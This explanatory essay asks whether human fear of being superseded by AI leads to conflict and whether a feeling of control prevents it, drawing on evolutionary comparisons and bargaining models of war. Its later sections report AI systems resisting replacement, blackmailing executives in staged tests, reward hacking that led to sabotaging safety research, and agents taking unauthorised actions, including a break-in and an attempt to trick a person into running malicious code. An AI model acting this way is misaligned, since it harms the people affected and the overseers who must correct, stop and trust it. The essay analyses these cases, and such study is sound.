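# Human Fear of Being Superseded by AI, and Whether a Feeling of Control Prevents Conflict

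## The claim and the terms it depends on

Fear of being superseded by artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that computer systems will replace humans as the most capable and powerful decision-makers on Earth. A New Zealand newspaper printed a version of this fear in 1863, before computers existed. Based on this fear, some writers predict that people who see a new intelligence overtaking them are likely to come into conflict with it or with those who build it. They sometimes add that people will avoid this conflict if they feel in control.

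Put together, the two claims make an argument in five steps:

1. AI systems come to exceed humans in the abilities that bring power.
2. People notice.
3. They take it as a loss of position.
4. They turn hostile to the AI systems or to the builders, or the AI systems turn hostile to them.
5. A feeling of control breaks the chain, either at step 3 (people who feel in control do not feel displaced) or at step 4 (they feel displaced but see no need to fight).

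The argument has no known founding text. Different writers supply different steps, and most of those who predict the conflict propose remedies other than a feeling of control, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole argument to any one of them.

Step 1 is still a forecast, but events have brought it closer. By late 2026 companies were running AI systems as agents. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, 2026) describes agents as able to make decisions on their own, use tools and work across several computer systems to complete a task. Agents can keep working for days. AI systems also do part of the research used to build their successors. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, named this loop among the dangers in September, according to *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (IBTimes UK). *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents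 misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

### Supersession and the belief in it

Supersession means that humans lose their place as the most capable and most powerful decision-makers. Perceived supersession is the belief that this is happening. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument depend only on the belief, which people can hold when supersession isn't happening and lack when it is.

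People may overestimate what AI can do. In November 2026, a run of technical failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", or superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. IBTimes UK reported more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft.

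People may also underestimate how far AI has superseded them. Supersession could happen through a handover, the transfer of important social decisions from people to AI systems. People can choose a handover (whether they should became a matter of dispute in 2026) or drift into one. A society that drifted could lose its position with few people noticing. Step 1 would then be true and step 2 false, so the argument would predict no human hostility, but this kind of peace would hardly satisfy anyone who wants people to stay in charge.

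### Writers who predict the conflict

The clearest short statement of the first half of the argument is in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman wrote that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, "they are going to have conflict". In this case, both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond".

The conclusion follows only if AI systems want dominance and only one party can hold it. Altman argued for neither condition. This version also doesn't depend on human feelings. Altman did remark that people base their self-worth on their intelligence, which comes close to step 3, but the conflict he describes comes from incompatible aims and would arise even if nobody felt humiliated.

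Altman's remedy was for people to merge with AI, perhaps by putting electrodes in their brains or just by becoming very close friends with a chatbot. Either way, there would be "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. He hardly treated control as an option. He thought the process "probably cannot be stopped" and described people as already under the control of their phones and social media feeds, although he did call for worldwide coordination. Torres (2026) objects in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that people who uploaded their minds to computers would no longer be human in any familiar sense. On that reading, a full merge prevents the war by removing humans as a separate party, so they are superseded anyway. Torres also reports that Altman has since changed his tone, writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not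 entities to replace them.

The idea that humans might lose their rank to machines was by then more than 150 years old. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler treated machines as a new line of evolving creatures. He asked what would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against all machines. He argued for war because people were growing more subservient to machines by the day and machines would gain the advantage over time, although they had not attacked anybody. The newsletter that reprinted the letter as *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* adds that it may have inspired the war against machines in the *Dune* novels.

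Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, said on BBC radio in 1951 that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people stayed in control by switching such machines off whenever it mattered, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the prospect to being superseded by the pig or the rat.

This is a problem for step 5, because Turing expected people to feel humiliated even if they could switch the machines off. If he was right, a feeling of control cannot break the chain at step 3, because the injury comes from being outranked, and people can be outranked by something they can switch off. Control would have to break the chain at step 4, by giving humbled people less reason to fight. In another broadcast that year, Turing predicted "great opposition" to building such machines, especially from intellectuals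 afraid for their jobs, and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. He did not say that the opposition would be violent.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later in China, did forecast violence. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, already predicted that brain-like computers would give rise to the main global political issue of the twenty-first century. *The Artilect War*, his 2008 conference paper, gives a fuller forecast. "Artilects" are artificial intellects vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" want to build them, "Terrans" want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. In the forecast, the Terrans' alarm turns to panic as machines improve. They assassinate the heads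 of brain-building companies and sabotage robot factories. Eventually they try to wipe out the Cosmists while they still can, reasoning that a few million deaths now are better than the extinction of the species later. The Cosmists have anticipated the attack and fight back, and billions die.

The evidence for this is thin. De Garis predicted billions of deaths by extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He inferred that humanity would be bitterly divided from votes among his lecture audiences, which split somewhere between 50/50 and 60/40 on whether to build artilects. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, and a close vote does not show that the voters would kill over the issue. De Garis also noted that most people were ambivalent.

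In his paper, de Garis wrote that some Cyborgs would argue for avoiding the clash by turning everyone into artilects, which is roughly the remedy Altman offered nine years later. De Garis expected merging to make matters worse, because Terrans would see an advanced Cyborg as just another artilect. Cyborgs in daily life would alarm Terrans further and bring the first strike nearer. Neither man tested his view, but a remedy for conflict between people and machines could still inflame conflict among people.

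### The second half

*Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a Platformer column published in April 2026 after an attack on Altman's house, states the second half of the claim most directly. It says that democracy gives people "a feeling of control over their own lives", and that those who believe they can rein in AI companies through votes and laws "will be much less likely to turn to violence".

The column contains no data on this point, and the claim is narrower than step 5 in two ways. It concerns violence by people against people, and it concerns control over companies rather than over AI systems. Voters might control a company that can no longer control what it built. The columnist was not recommending a feeling of control for its own sake, and spends much of the column complaining that OpenAI has lobbied against the laws through which the public might exercise some control.

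Scholars who study conflict between humans and AI systems propose remedies that don't depend on making people feel in control. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein recommends measuring AI systems' abilities better, capping increases in those abilities, designing the systems to be more like humans, and giving them a place in democratic institutions. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems basic private law rights because trade creates value for both sides while violence destroys it, though they concede that catastrophic conflict could still arise. Some of these measures might well make people feel less in control, since a person uneasy about losing rank to machines may not be reassured by seeing them vote.

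### Perceived control and actual control

Perceived control is people's belief that they can direct, correct or stop AI systems. Actual control is the ability to do so, whether or not anyone believes it exists.

Psychologists have long made this distinction in other parts of life. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides perceived control into contingency, the belief that an outcome can be controlled at all, and competence, the belief that one can bring it about oneself. A citizen who is sure that governments could halt AI development, but equally sure that she cannot influence any government, has the first belief and lacks the second. A promise that "AI is controllable" would not help her much. When people believe they have control and do not, psychologists call this an illusion of control.

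*A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than 100 terms that researchers had used for control. It separates objective control, subjective control and experiences of control, and distinguishes the terms by who acts, by what means and to what end. The phrase "humans control AI" is vague on all three points. An engineer can shut down a server, and a legislator can vote to ban a product. Most people can do neither, and they may want control over their own jobs more than over any machine. A survey finding that people feel "in control of AI" is hard to interpret unless we know which of these kinds of control they had in mind.

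A United Nations scientific panel on AI supplies a usable test for actual control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" is important because an off switch that works only while the system is doing nothing wrong gives no actual control, and one that is too disruptive to use gives very little. Banks in the United States seem to recognize the second problem. Reuters found that, along with tighter limits on what their agents can reach, some were drawing up plans to keep operations running if they had to shut an agent down.

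Two questions therefore need separate answers: whether a feeling of control makes conflict less likely, and whether it protects people from losing control. A population that wrongly believed it could switch AI off might be peaceful but unprotected. A population that had a working off switch but was still frightened would be safer from AI, though perhaps more dangerous to the people who make it.

### Two kinds of conflict

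Human–AI conflict is hostile action between humans and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Conflict over AI is hostile action among humans about AI, such as an attack on a developer or a data centre. Altman's conflict between two species is of the first kind. De Garis forecast a war of the second kind, set off by fear of the first.

Goldstein argues that human–AI conflict requires three conditions. The AI systems must have goals that conflict with those of humans. They must be able to reason strategically, which means anticipating what others will decide and planning accordingly. And they must have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. If the systems were much stronger, it would no longer make sense to speak of a conflict between two sides, and Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on anthills. Step 1 of the argument is therefore too loose.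 "Exceeding humans" has to mean exceeding them by a small enough margin that both sides still have something to gain or lose by fighting.

Conflict over AI requires only that people be frightened or angry enough. It could break out over AI systems that have no goals, or over powers that people wrongly believe the systems have.

Evidence about one kind of conflict is therefore weak evidence about the other. An arson attack on a data centre shows that some people will use violence over AI, but not whether any AI system would fight back. A test in which an agent breaks its rules is evidence of what AI systems may do, but hardly any evidence of how the public will react. An agent that breaks a rule also isn't necessarily hostile. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI described its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a by-product of the agents' attempts to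 solve their evaluation.

The remedy in step 5 also works differently in each case. In conflict over AI, everyone involved is human, so a feeling of control could directly affect the person who might otherwise attack. In human–AI conflict, only the humans have that feeling. It might stop them from striking first, which could matter if the AI systems would have struck back. But people's feeling of security gives an AI system whose goals clash with theirs no reason to hold off, and it may make them easier to surprise.

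## The comparison with species that evolved

Nobody can yet observe how something more intelligent than humans would treat them, so many writers argue from how humans came to dominate other animals. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, sets out the steps in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat of human extinction or permanent ruin). In this argument, when people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get it because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" appears with better abilities, people will lose control over the future, and AI will be that species.

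The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas still live in the wild, but people decide how much forest they keep. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He likes it as an aid to intuition but says its logic is far from airtight.

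The comparison mixes three claims that could be true or false separately:

- Two kinds of creature that need the same resources cannot both have them.
- Less capable relatives of humans fared badly, so humans would fare badly next to something more capable.
- Anything intelligent will want to survive and dominate, as evolved animals do.

### Competition for the same resources

Ecologists have a precise version of the claim about resources, called the principle of competitive exclusion. Two species cannot live together indefinitely in a stable environment if both depend on the same limiting resource, meaning one whose shortage stops a population from growing. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested the idea in the 1930s with single-celled *Paramecium*. Two species each thrived alone on a diet of bacteria, but when he put them together, one died out. He also found that species could coexist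 if one fed on bacteria floating in the water and the other on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

Suppose that species A grows whenever the food supply is above some level *a* and shrinks whenever it is below. Species B does the same at a higher level, *b*. Species A keeps growing and eating until the food falls to *a*. That is too little for B, which shrinks until none are left. Both populations could hold steady only if *a* and *b* happened to be equal. If there are two limiting resources, each species may be limited by a different one, and then neither has to die out.

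Competitive exclusion is a model of how one population replaces another, in which the species that can survive on the fewest resources wins. The winner need not be cleverer (*Paramecium* has no brain) or attack its competitor, so AI could supersede humans this way without any conflict between them.

People and AI systems probably don't share a limiting resource in this sense. People run short of food, fresh water and habitable land, while AI systems run short of chips and electricity. These needs overlap, since data centres take up land, many use water for cooling, and people want electricity too. But AI systems don't yet multiply on their own. Data centres are built because people pay for them, so for now any conflict over their electricity is between people.

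The overlap could grow if AI systems came to acquire resources for themselves. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who says that to run on a better chip of its own design, an AI would need factories that consume huge amounts of energy and take in materials from all over the world. Naam's point was that the physical world slows everything down, but his example also shows how much AI systems depend on human industry. Any AI system trying to keep running therefore has a reason to leave that industry alone, unless it could run the factories without people.

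Altman's version in "The Merge" avoids the question of overlap, because the thing both sides want there is dominance itself.

Species that compete or threaten each other often stop well short of exterminating each other. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, though the wolves could easily eat them. Zoologists suspect that the monkeys gain protection from other predators and the wolves get help in finding rodents. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do. Most pairs of species, such as humans and plankton, ignore each other. Greater ability doesn't obviously make extermination more likely. An AI system that could easily wipe people out could probably also avoid them easily, or trade with them, whereas people have never been able to trade with ants because they cannot talk to them.

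This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nature allows only one outcome, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely each outcome is. Most pairs of species hardly ever meet, so they are bound to be at peace. Animals that lived where people wanted to hunt or farm are a fairer comparison, and many of those did badly. Human indifference did not protect the rainforest species that people destroyed without a thought. Cooperation lasts only while each side has something the other needs. People kept millions of working horses, for example, until engines did the work more cheaply.

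Some of the peaceful outcomes would also leave people without actual control. A well-kept cat has no conflict with its owner, but it doesn't decide where it lives.

### The fate of less capable relatives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked the off switch on humanity, though they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

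Archaeologists still dispute why the Neanderthals vanished. The possible causes include climate, small numbers, competition and interbreeding with modern humans, so their disappearance is poor evidence of a war won by the cleverer species. The decline of the great apes is easier to explain. People cleared their forests and hunted them, mostly without wanting to wipe them out. If this is the right precedent, AI is more likely to harm people as a by-product of other aims than to fight them.

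*Will malign AI agents control the future?*, which AI Impacts last edited in 2023, rates the argument that greater intelligence leads to dominance as "somewhat suggestive" but apparently not valid, meaning that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. The argument depends on a general rule that more intelligent creatures dominate less intelligent ones, and the animal kingdom doesn't follow one. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it isn't clear that they dominate moths in any sense. Similarly, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. The group adds that it may be possible to construct a valid version of the argument.

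Another objection is that humans may owe their position less to individual brainpower than to culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on, so a single human in the forest has no great advantage over a chimpanzee. This offers little reassurance, because AI systems can also draw on stored knowledge and pass it on. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is trained on a large part of humanity's written knowledge, and developers can copy the finished model as often as they like. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) states the argument in terms of "cognitive and coordination abilities", which includes some of the abilities that culture gives people.

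Grace and Young also list a counterargument from human history. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today but do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. However, some colonised peoples did not survive, and even the countries that regained independence had often lost control of their affairs for generations, as humans would if they were superseded.

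A valid version of the argument would need something like Goldstein's condition that the AI systems' goals conflict with those of humans. It would also need the premise, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo made explicit in 2020, that the systems' advantage extends to the abilities people use to keep control. The conclusion would then depend mostly on these premises, and the gorillas would mainly be an illustration.

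In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes humanity's control over its own fate to its unique mental abilities, and points out that chimpanzees have no such control. But he says that losing first place in intelligence might not be much cause for concern on its own, because people might hope to stay in charge by many means. People choose how to train AI systems and which ones to run, whereas gorillas played no part in designing humans. Ord worries that researchers are finding it much harder than expected to turn this advantage into reliable control.

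### Drives that came from natural selection

The claim about motives has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans want to beat rivals and accumulate resources, he argued, because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. In his view, people who expect a clever machine to overthrow its masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself. In *Popular Science* three years later, he compared the fear to worrying that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

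Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence doesn't generate a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They also argued that intelligence and dominance are only loosely linked even among animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

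Brad Allenby's *Why It's a Mistake to Compare A.I. With Human Intelligence* (Slate, 2016) calls human intelligence "evolved intelligence", or E.I. He described it as a patchwork of shortcuts that let an ape's brain, with its limited attention and memory, cope with a complicated world. Emotion is one of these shortcuts, because it saves long deliberation. An AI would work under different limits. The width of a birth canal wouldn't restrict its size, for example, and Allenby saw no reason why it should need emotions as people do, or the reflex to follow a mob. He wrote that much of what people fear is "a much more competent E.I.", which they confuse with AI.

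Some of the supporting claims have held up poorly. Pinker wrote in 2015 that there would be plenty of time for correction, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage", and in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. By 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. But the central point doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses, and it refutes the claim that intelligence brings with it a will to survive and dominate. It doesn't settle whether AI systems could acquire similar behaviour in some other way.

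### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, described one such route that needs no instinct. They argued that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means.

After the Scientific American article appeared, Russell gave a minimal example in a public exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person switches the robot off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and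 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better however small *p* is, and this result doesn't depend on hatred, ambition or fear of death.

Zador's objection, that people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, amounts to adding a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is *c*, the robot should press only when *c* is smaller than *p*. LeCun would add a penalty on purpose. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in it, and that they could add further terms whenever a problem appeared. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. That argument holds for tasks that end, but not for a goal that never ends, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another participant had raised.

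Russell's arithmetic is right for the robot he described. The two sides disagreed about whether real designers will get the objective right, and both cited Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and he took this to show that people can correct a bad objective. Russell took the same history as proof that a company had given a bad objective to a very powerful system.

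Zador also said that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that this was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. People would be unable to stop such a robot even if it never came into conflict with them.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of closing the gap and that Russell would not, given the stakes. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later comment on the debate, expresses doubt that anyone significantly changed their mind.

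Pinker asked why a machine would ever want to disable its safeguards. In the coffee robot example, the reason is that the safeguards might stop it from getting the coffee. Ord makes the same point about systems that learn by maximising a reward, which would avoid shutdown without feeling fear or resentment. This argument is most convincing for a machine that pursues only one fixed objective, and it is unclear how closely a language model resembles such a machine.

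### Selection among AI systems, and learning from human writing

AI systems might also undergo a form of natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection requires only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread, so it can happen without genes. AI systems arguably meet all three conditions, because companies release many variants, build new ones from old ones and drop those that fail in the market. Competition could then favour traits that are "selfish" in the biologist's sense, meaning that they help their bearers spread at the expense of others. A system that its users find hard to give up would have such a trait, whether or not it wanted to spread.

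People do much of the selecting in AI development, though, and when people bred wolves into dogs they got tamer animals. A company that discards disobedient models might get the same result. But the company can select only for what it can see, so it may end up with models that merely behave well under inspection.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce traits nobody asked for. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained models on coding tasks with loopholes that allowed high scores. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging safety research, although the training process had selected for high scores and not for sabotage. Hendrycks's forecast concerns competition among whole systems over years, which is far beyond what this experiment tested.

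AI could also acquire the behavior of an evolved species more directly, from human writing. Developers train language models to predict text, nearly all of which came from people. That text is full of characters who fight for their lives, scheme against rivals and take revenge, and it includes decades of stories about computers that refuse to let anyone switch them off. A model could reproduce these patterns without a survival instinct and without reasoning that it must stay on to finish a task. Pinker, Allenby, Zador and LeCun all wrote before such models became the dominant form of AI. Their argument that a designed mind need not resemble an evolved one still holds, but developers have since chosen to train AI on what evolved minds wrote.

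### Tests in which models faced replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what models do when they face replacement or when their goals conflict with their employer's. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the design, in which researchers gave a model a fictional scenario and access to an invented company's emails. In the best-known version, the model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In many runs the models acted against the company, sometimes by blackmail, to defend their earlier goal or prevent their replacement.

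The researchers tested 16 leading models. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, a range that appears to cover only the models that blackmailed most often. Models often disobeyed direct instructions not to cause harm. They also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in the notes they wrote before acting than when they treated it as a test.

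These percentages don't estimate how often AI systems would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenario to force a choice and presented the threat and the means of blackmail together. The motive behind the results is also disputed, and there are at least four possible explanations.

One possibility is that the models were playing along with an obvious test. Blackmail was less common when a model wrote in its notes that it suspected a test, which is evidence against this. But the notes may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour, and a model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test.

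Another explanation is that the models were protecting their goals, as the coffee robot does. This fits the runs in which the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. It doesn't fit a follow-up by a researcher named Gomez, which *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also describes. In that follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 used sensitive information to pressure people even when the models faced no goal conflict and no imminent threat to their autonomy.

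The models may instead have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Emails about a secret affair and a looming shutdown resemble the setup of a thriller, and a system trained to predict text might write the next scene. This would also explain Gomez's result. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. She calls one often-repeated story, in which GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving an online puzzle for it, "wildly misleading". But if an agent with access to a company's email sends a blackmail threat, the executive has the same problem whether the agent meant it or was continuing a story.

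The last possibility is that models have acquired something like an attachment to their own continuation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It measures how much models resist an upgrade that would replace them, and how the wording changes that resistance. Calling the successor a "competitor" raised resistance by 5 percentage points. Calling it a "finetuned version" of the current model (the same model after further training) lowered resistance by 8.7 points in an ordinary model and by 16.5 points in one that reasons at length before answering. Telling the model to be honest, helpful and harmless made no measurable difference. Some resistance remained even when the researchers explicitly ordered models to accept replacement.

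*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* concludes from this that models resist a break in identity and that self-preservation works as an objective competing with their safety instructions. The data support the first conclusion better than the second. A model that cared only about its goals would also prefer a finetuned version of itself, because that version would probably share them. A model that imitated people would also object less to an heir than to a rival, as people do. But the experiment does make it unlikely that the models resisted only because nobody had told them not to.

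The critics were right that AI systems have no inherited survival instinct, but the systems have still acted to preserve themselves, at least in staged settings, which the critics thought they would not do. Changing a single word can affect this behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that it is much like an animal's fear of death.

### The human side of the comparison

The evolutionary argument applies without any of these difficulties to humans. Their rivalry and their fear did come from natural selection.

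Several writers who reject the fear of AI attribute it to human evolution. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) calls the alarm of some very smart people a cognitive bias rooted in their evolved psychology. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), which includes Pinker's essay, argues that as human groups grew larger, individuals did better if they could manipulate and deceive others, tell friends from foes and keep score of slights and favours. This contributor is therefore not surprised that people's first thought about thinking machines is how the machines might threaten them. Another contributor concludes that people are the ones to worry about, because they acquired their ambitions in cut-throat competition and machines did not.

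This supports step 4 of the argument, the turn to hostility, more strongly for people than for AI systems, but the support is still loose. These writers offer a plausible history of human suspicion, but they don't measure how people respond to AI. Evolution also made people unusually good at cooperating with strangers, so we can't predict from a disposition to rivalry when people will compete rather than cooperate.

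The origin of a fear does not show that it is mistaken. People probably evolved to be wary of snakes, and some snakes are venomous. If an AI system resists shutdown because that would interfere with its task, a person who fears it for the wrong reason may still be right to want a working off switch.

An evolved sense of rivalry may also lead people to see the wrong party as a rival. It developed when their rivals were mostly other people, who had faces, allies and intentions that one could guess at. A language model has no face or allies, and perhaps no intentions that one could guess at, but the companies that build it have all three.

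## Why a side that expects to lose power may attack first

Two sides that don't hate each other can still go to war because one is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise to treat the other well later. Political scientists developed this explanation for wars between states, and several writers have applied it to humans and AI systems. It doesn't assume evolved drives, so the objection that machines lack them does not refute it.

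### The bargaining model of war

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of the puzzle of why rational leaders go to war. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce.

Goldstein, who builds his account of human–AI conflict on Fearon's model, describes two sides, A and B, that dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. On average, war gives A *p*(1 − *d*) and B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful split leaves an extra *d* for the two sides to share. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any split that gives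 A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both sides than war.

Bargaining can still fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of victory at 80%. Each then expects 0.64 from war, and no division of a pot worth 1 can give them both that much.

Bargaining can also fail when the sides agree about their odds of winning a war. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some split to war, but at least one has no reason to trust the other to keep to it. A coming shift in power creates this problem. Whatever the rising side promises today, it can demand a better deal later, when the other side will have little to threaten it with. The declining side may therefore launch a preventive attack while it can still win, and the rising side may foresee this and strike even earlier.

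Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, which some scholars think was meant to stop Russia from growing stronger. But declining powers don't always attack. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, whose work Goldstein draws on, the motive is much weaker when the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leader. The motive also depends on how confident the declining side is of winning now.

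### A worked example

Suppose humans and an AI system compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. In each period, the AI offers humans a share, and they either accept it or fight. The AI cannot commit to future offers. Humans would win a war with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

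In the second period, war would be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0 to humans, so the AI can keep the whole prize and humans can do no better than accept. The most they can get from peace is therefore the whole prize in the first period and nothing in the second, a total of 1.0. Fighting in the first period is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6, so they attack even if the AI offers them that period's whole prize.

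The attack wastes 0.4 and leaves the AI with an expected 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 0.9 in each period, for a total of 1.8, and left the AI with 0.2. But the AI would have no reason to hand over the 0.9 in the second period, and humans can foresee this.

Now suppose that humans wrongly believe their chance of winning will still be 0.9 in the second period. They expect war to be worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to them then, so they think the AI will have to offer at least that much. They could therefore expect up to 1.7 from peace, which is more than the 1.6 they could get by fighting now, so they wait. The AI needs to offer only 0.9 in the first period, because 0.9 plus the expected 0.7 equals 1.6.

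If humans learn the truth before the second period, they accept a share of zero. If they keep the false belief, they reject any share below 0.7. The AI expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from a war, so it will not offer more than 0.4. Humans reject the offer and fight a war they have a four in five chance of losing.

| What humans believe about the second period | What happens | Humans' expected total | AI's expected total |
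|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, from the start | They attack in the first period | 1.6 | 0 |
| A falsehood, until the second period begins | They wait, then accept nothing | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A falsehood, to the end | They wait, then fight and probably lose | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In this example, a false feeling of control prevents the early war, but it lowers the human payoff by 0.7 and leads either to a later war or to dispossession without one. The AI benefits from the humans' mistake in the first period, when an accurate human forecast would lead to war. In the second period, the AI would do better if humans learned the truth, because it gets 1 if they surrender and only 0.6 if there is a war.

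Lasting actual control would prevent a fight, because if humans really had a 0.9 chance in the second period, the AI would have to offer them 0.7. High costs can also prevent the attack, but without protecting anyone. If people depended on AI so heavily that fighting it would cost them more than 0.8, they would wait even if they knew their later share would be zero.

### Why humans and AI systems might fail to agree

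Goldstein argues that bargaining is more likely to fail between humans and AI systems than between states. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, so war in his account doesn't depend on rage or panic. It also doesn't require the AI systems to have a government. They might first go on strike at companies that employ them, then pool money and protect one another, and eventually fight a civil war inside a weak state.

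States can judge one another's strength from past wars, familiar weapons and known military spending, but nobody has fought a war against AI systems. Benchmark scores do not translate into odds of victory, and developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. The fighting might centre on networks and information, where there is little past experience. The two sides might still agree on the odds if they were uncertain in the same way, but Goldstein doubts they would agree, because AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people and each side has a reason to bluff.

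He also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever become full agents, and they may keep assuming that such systems will always be docile. In effect, they would put their own chance of victory at 1. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, these people would demand a share of at least 0.8. An AI system with an even chance of winning would concede no more than 0.6, so the two sides would go to war.

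This contradicts step 5 of the argument, in which a feeling of control prevents conflict. People in the worked example who overrated their future strength put off a preventive attack, while people in Goldstein's case who overrate their present strength refuse a compromise they ought to accept. A false feeling of control can therefore delay a war or start one, depending on what people are deciding.

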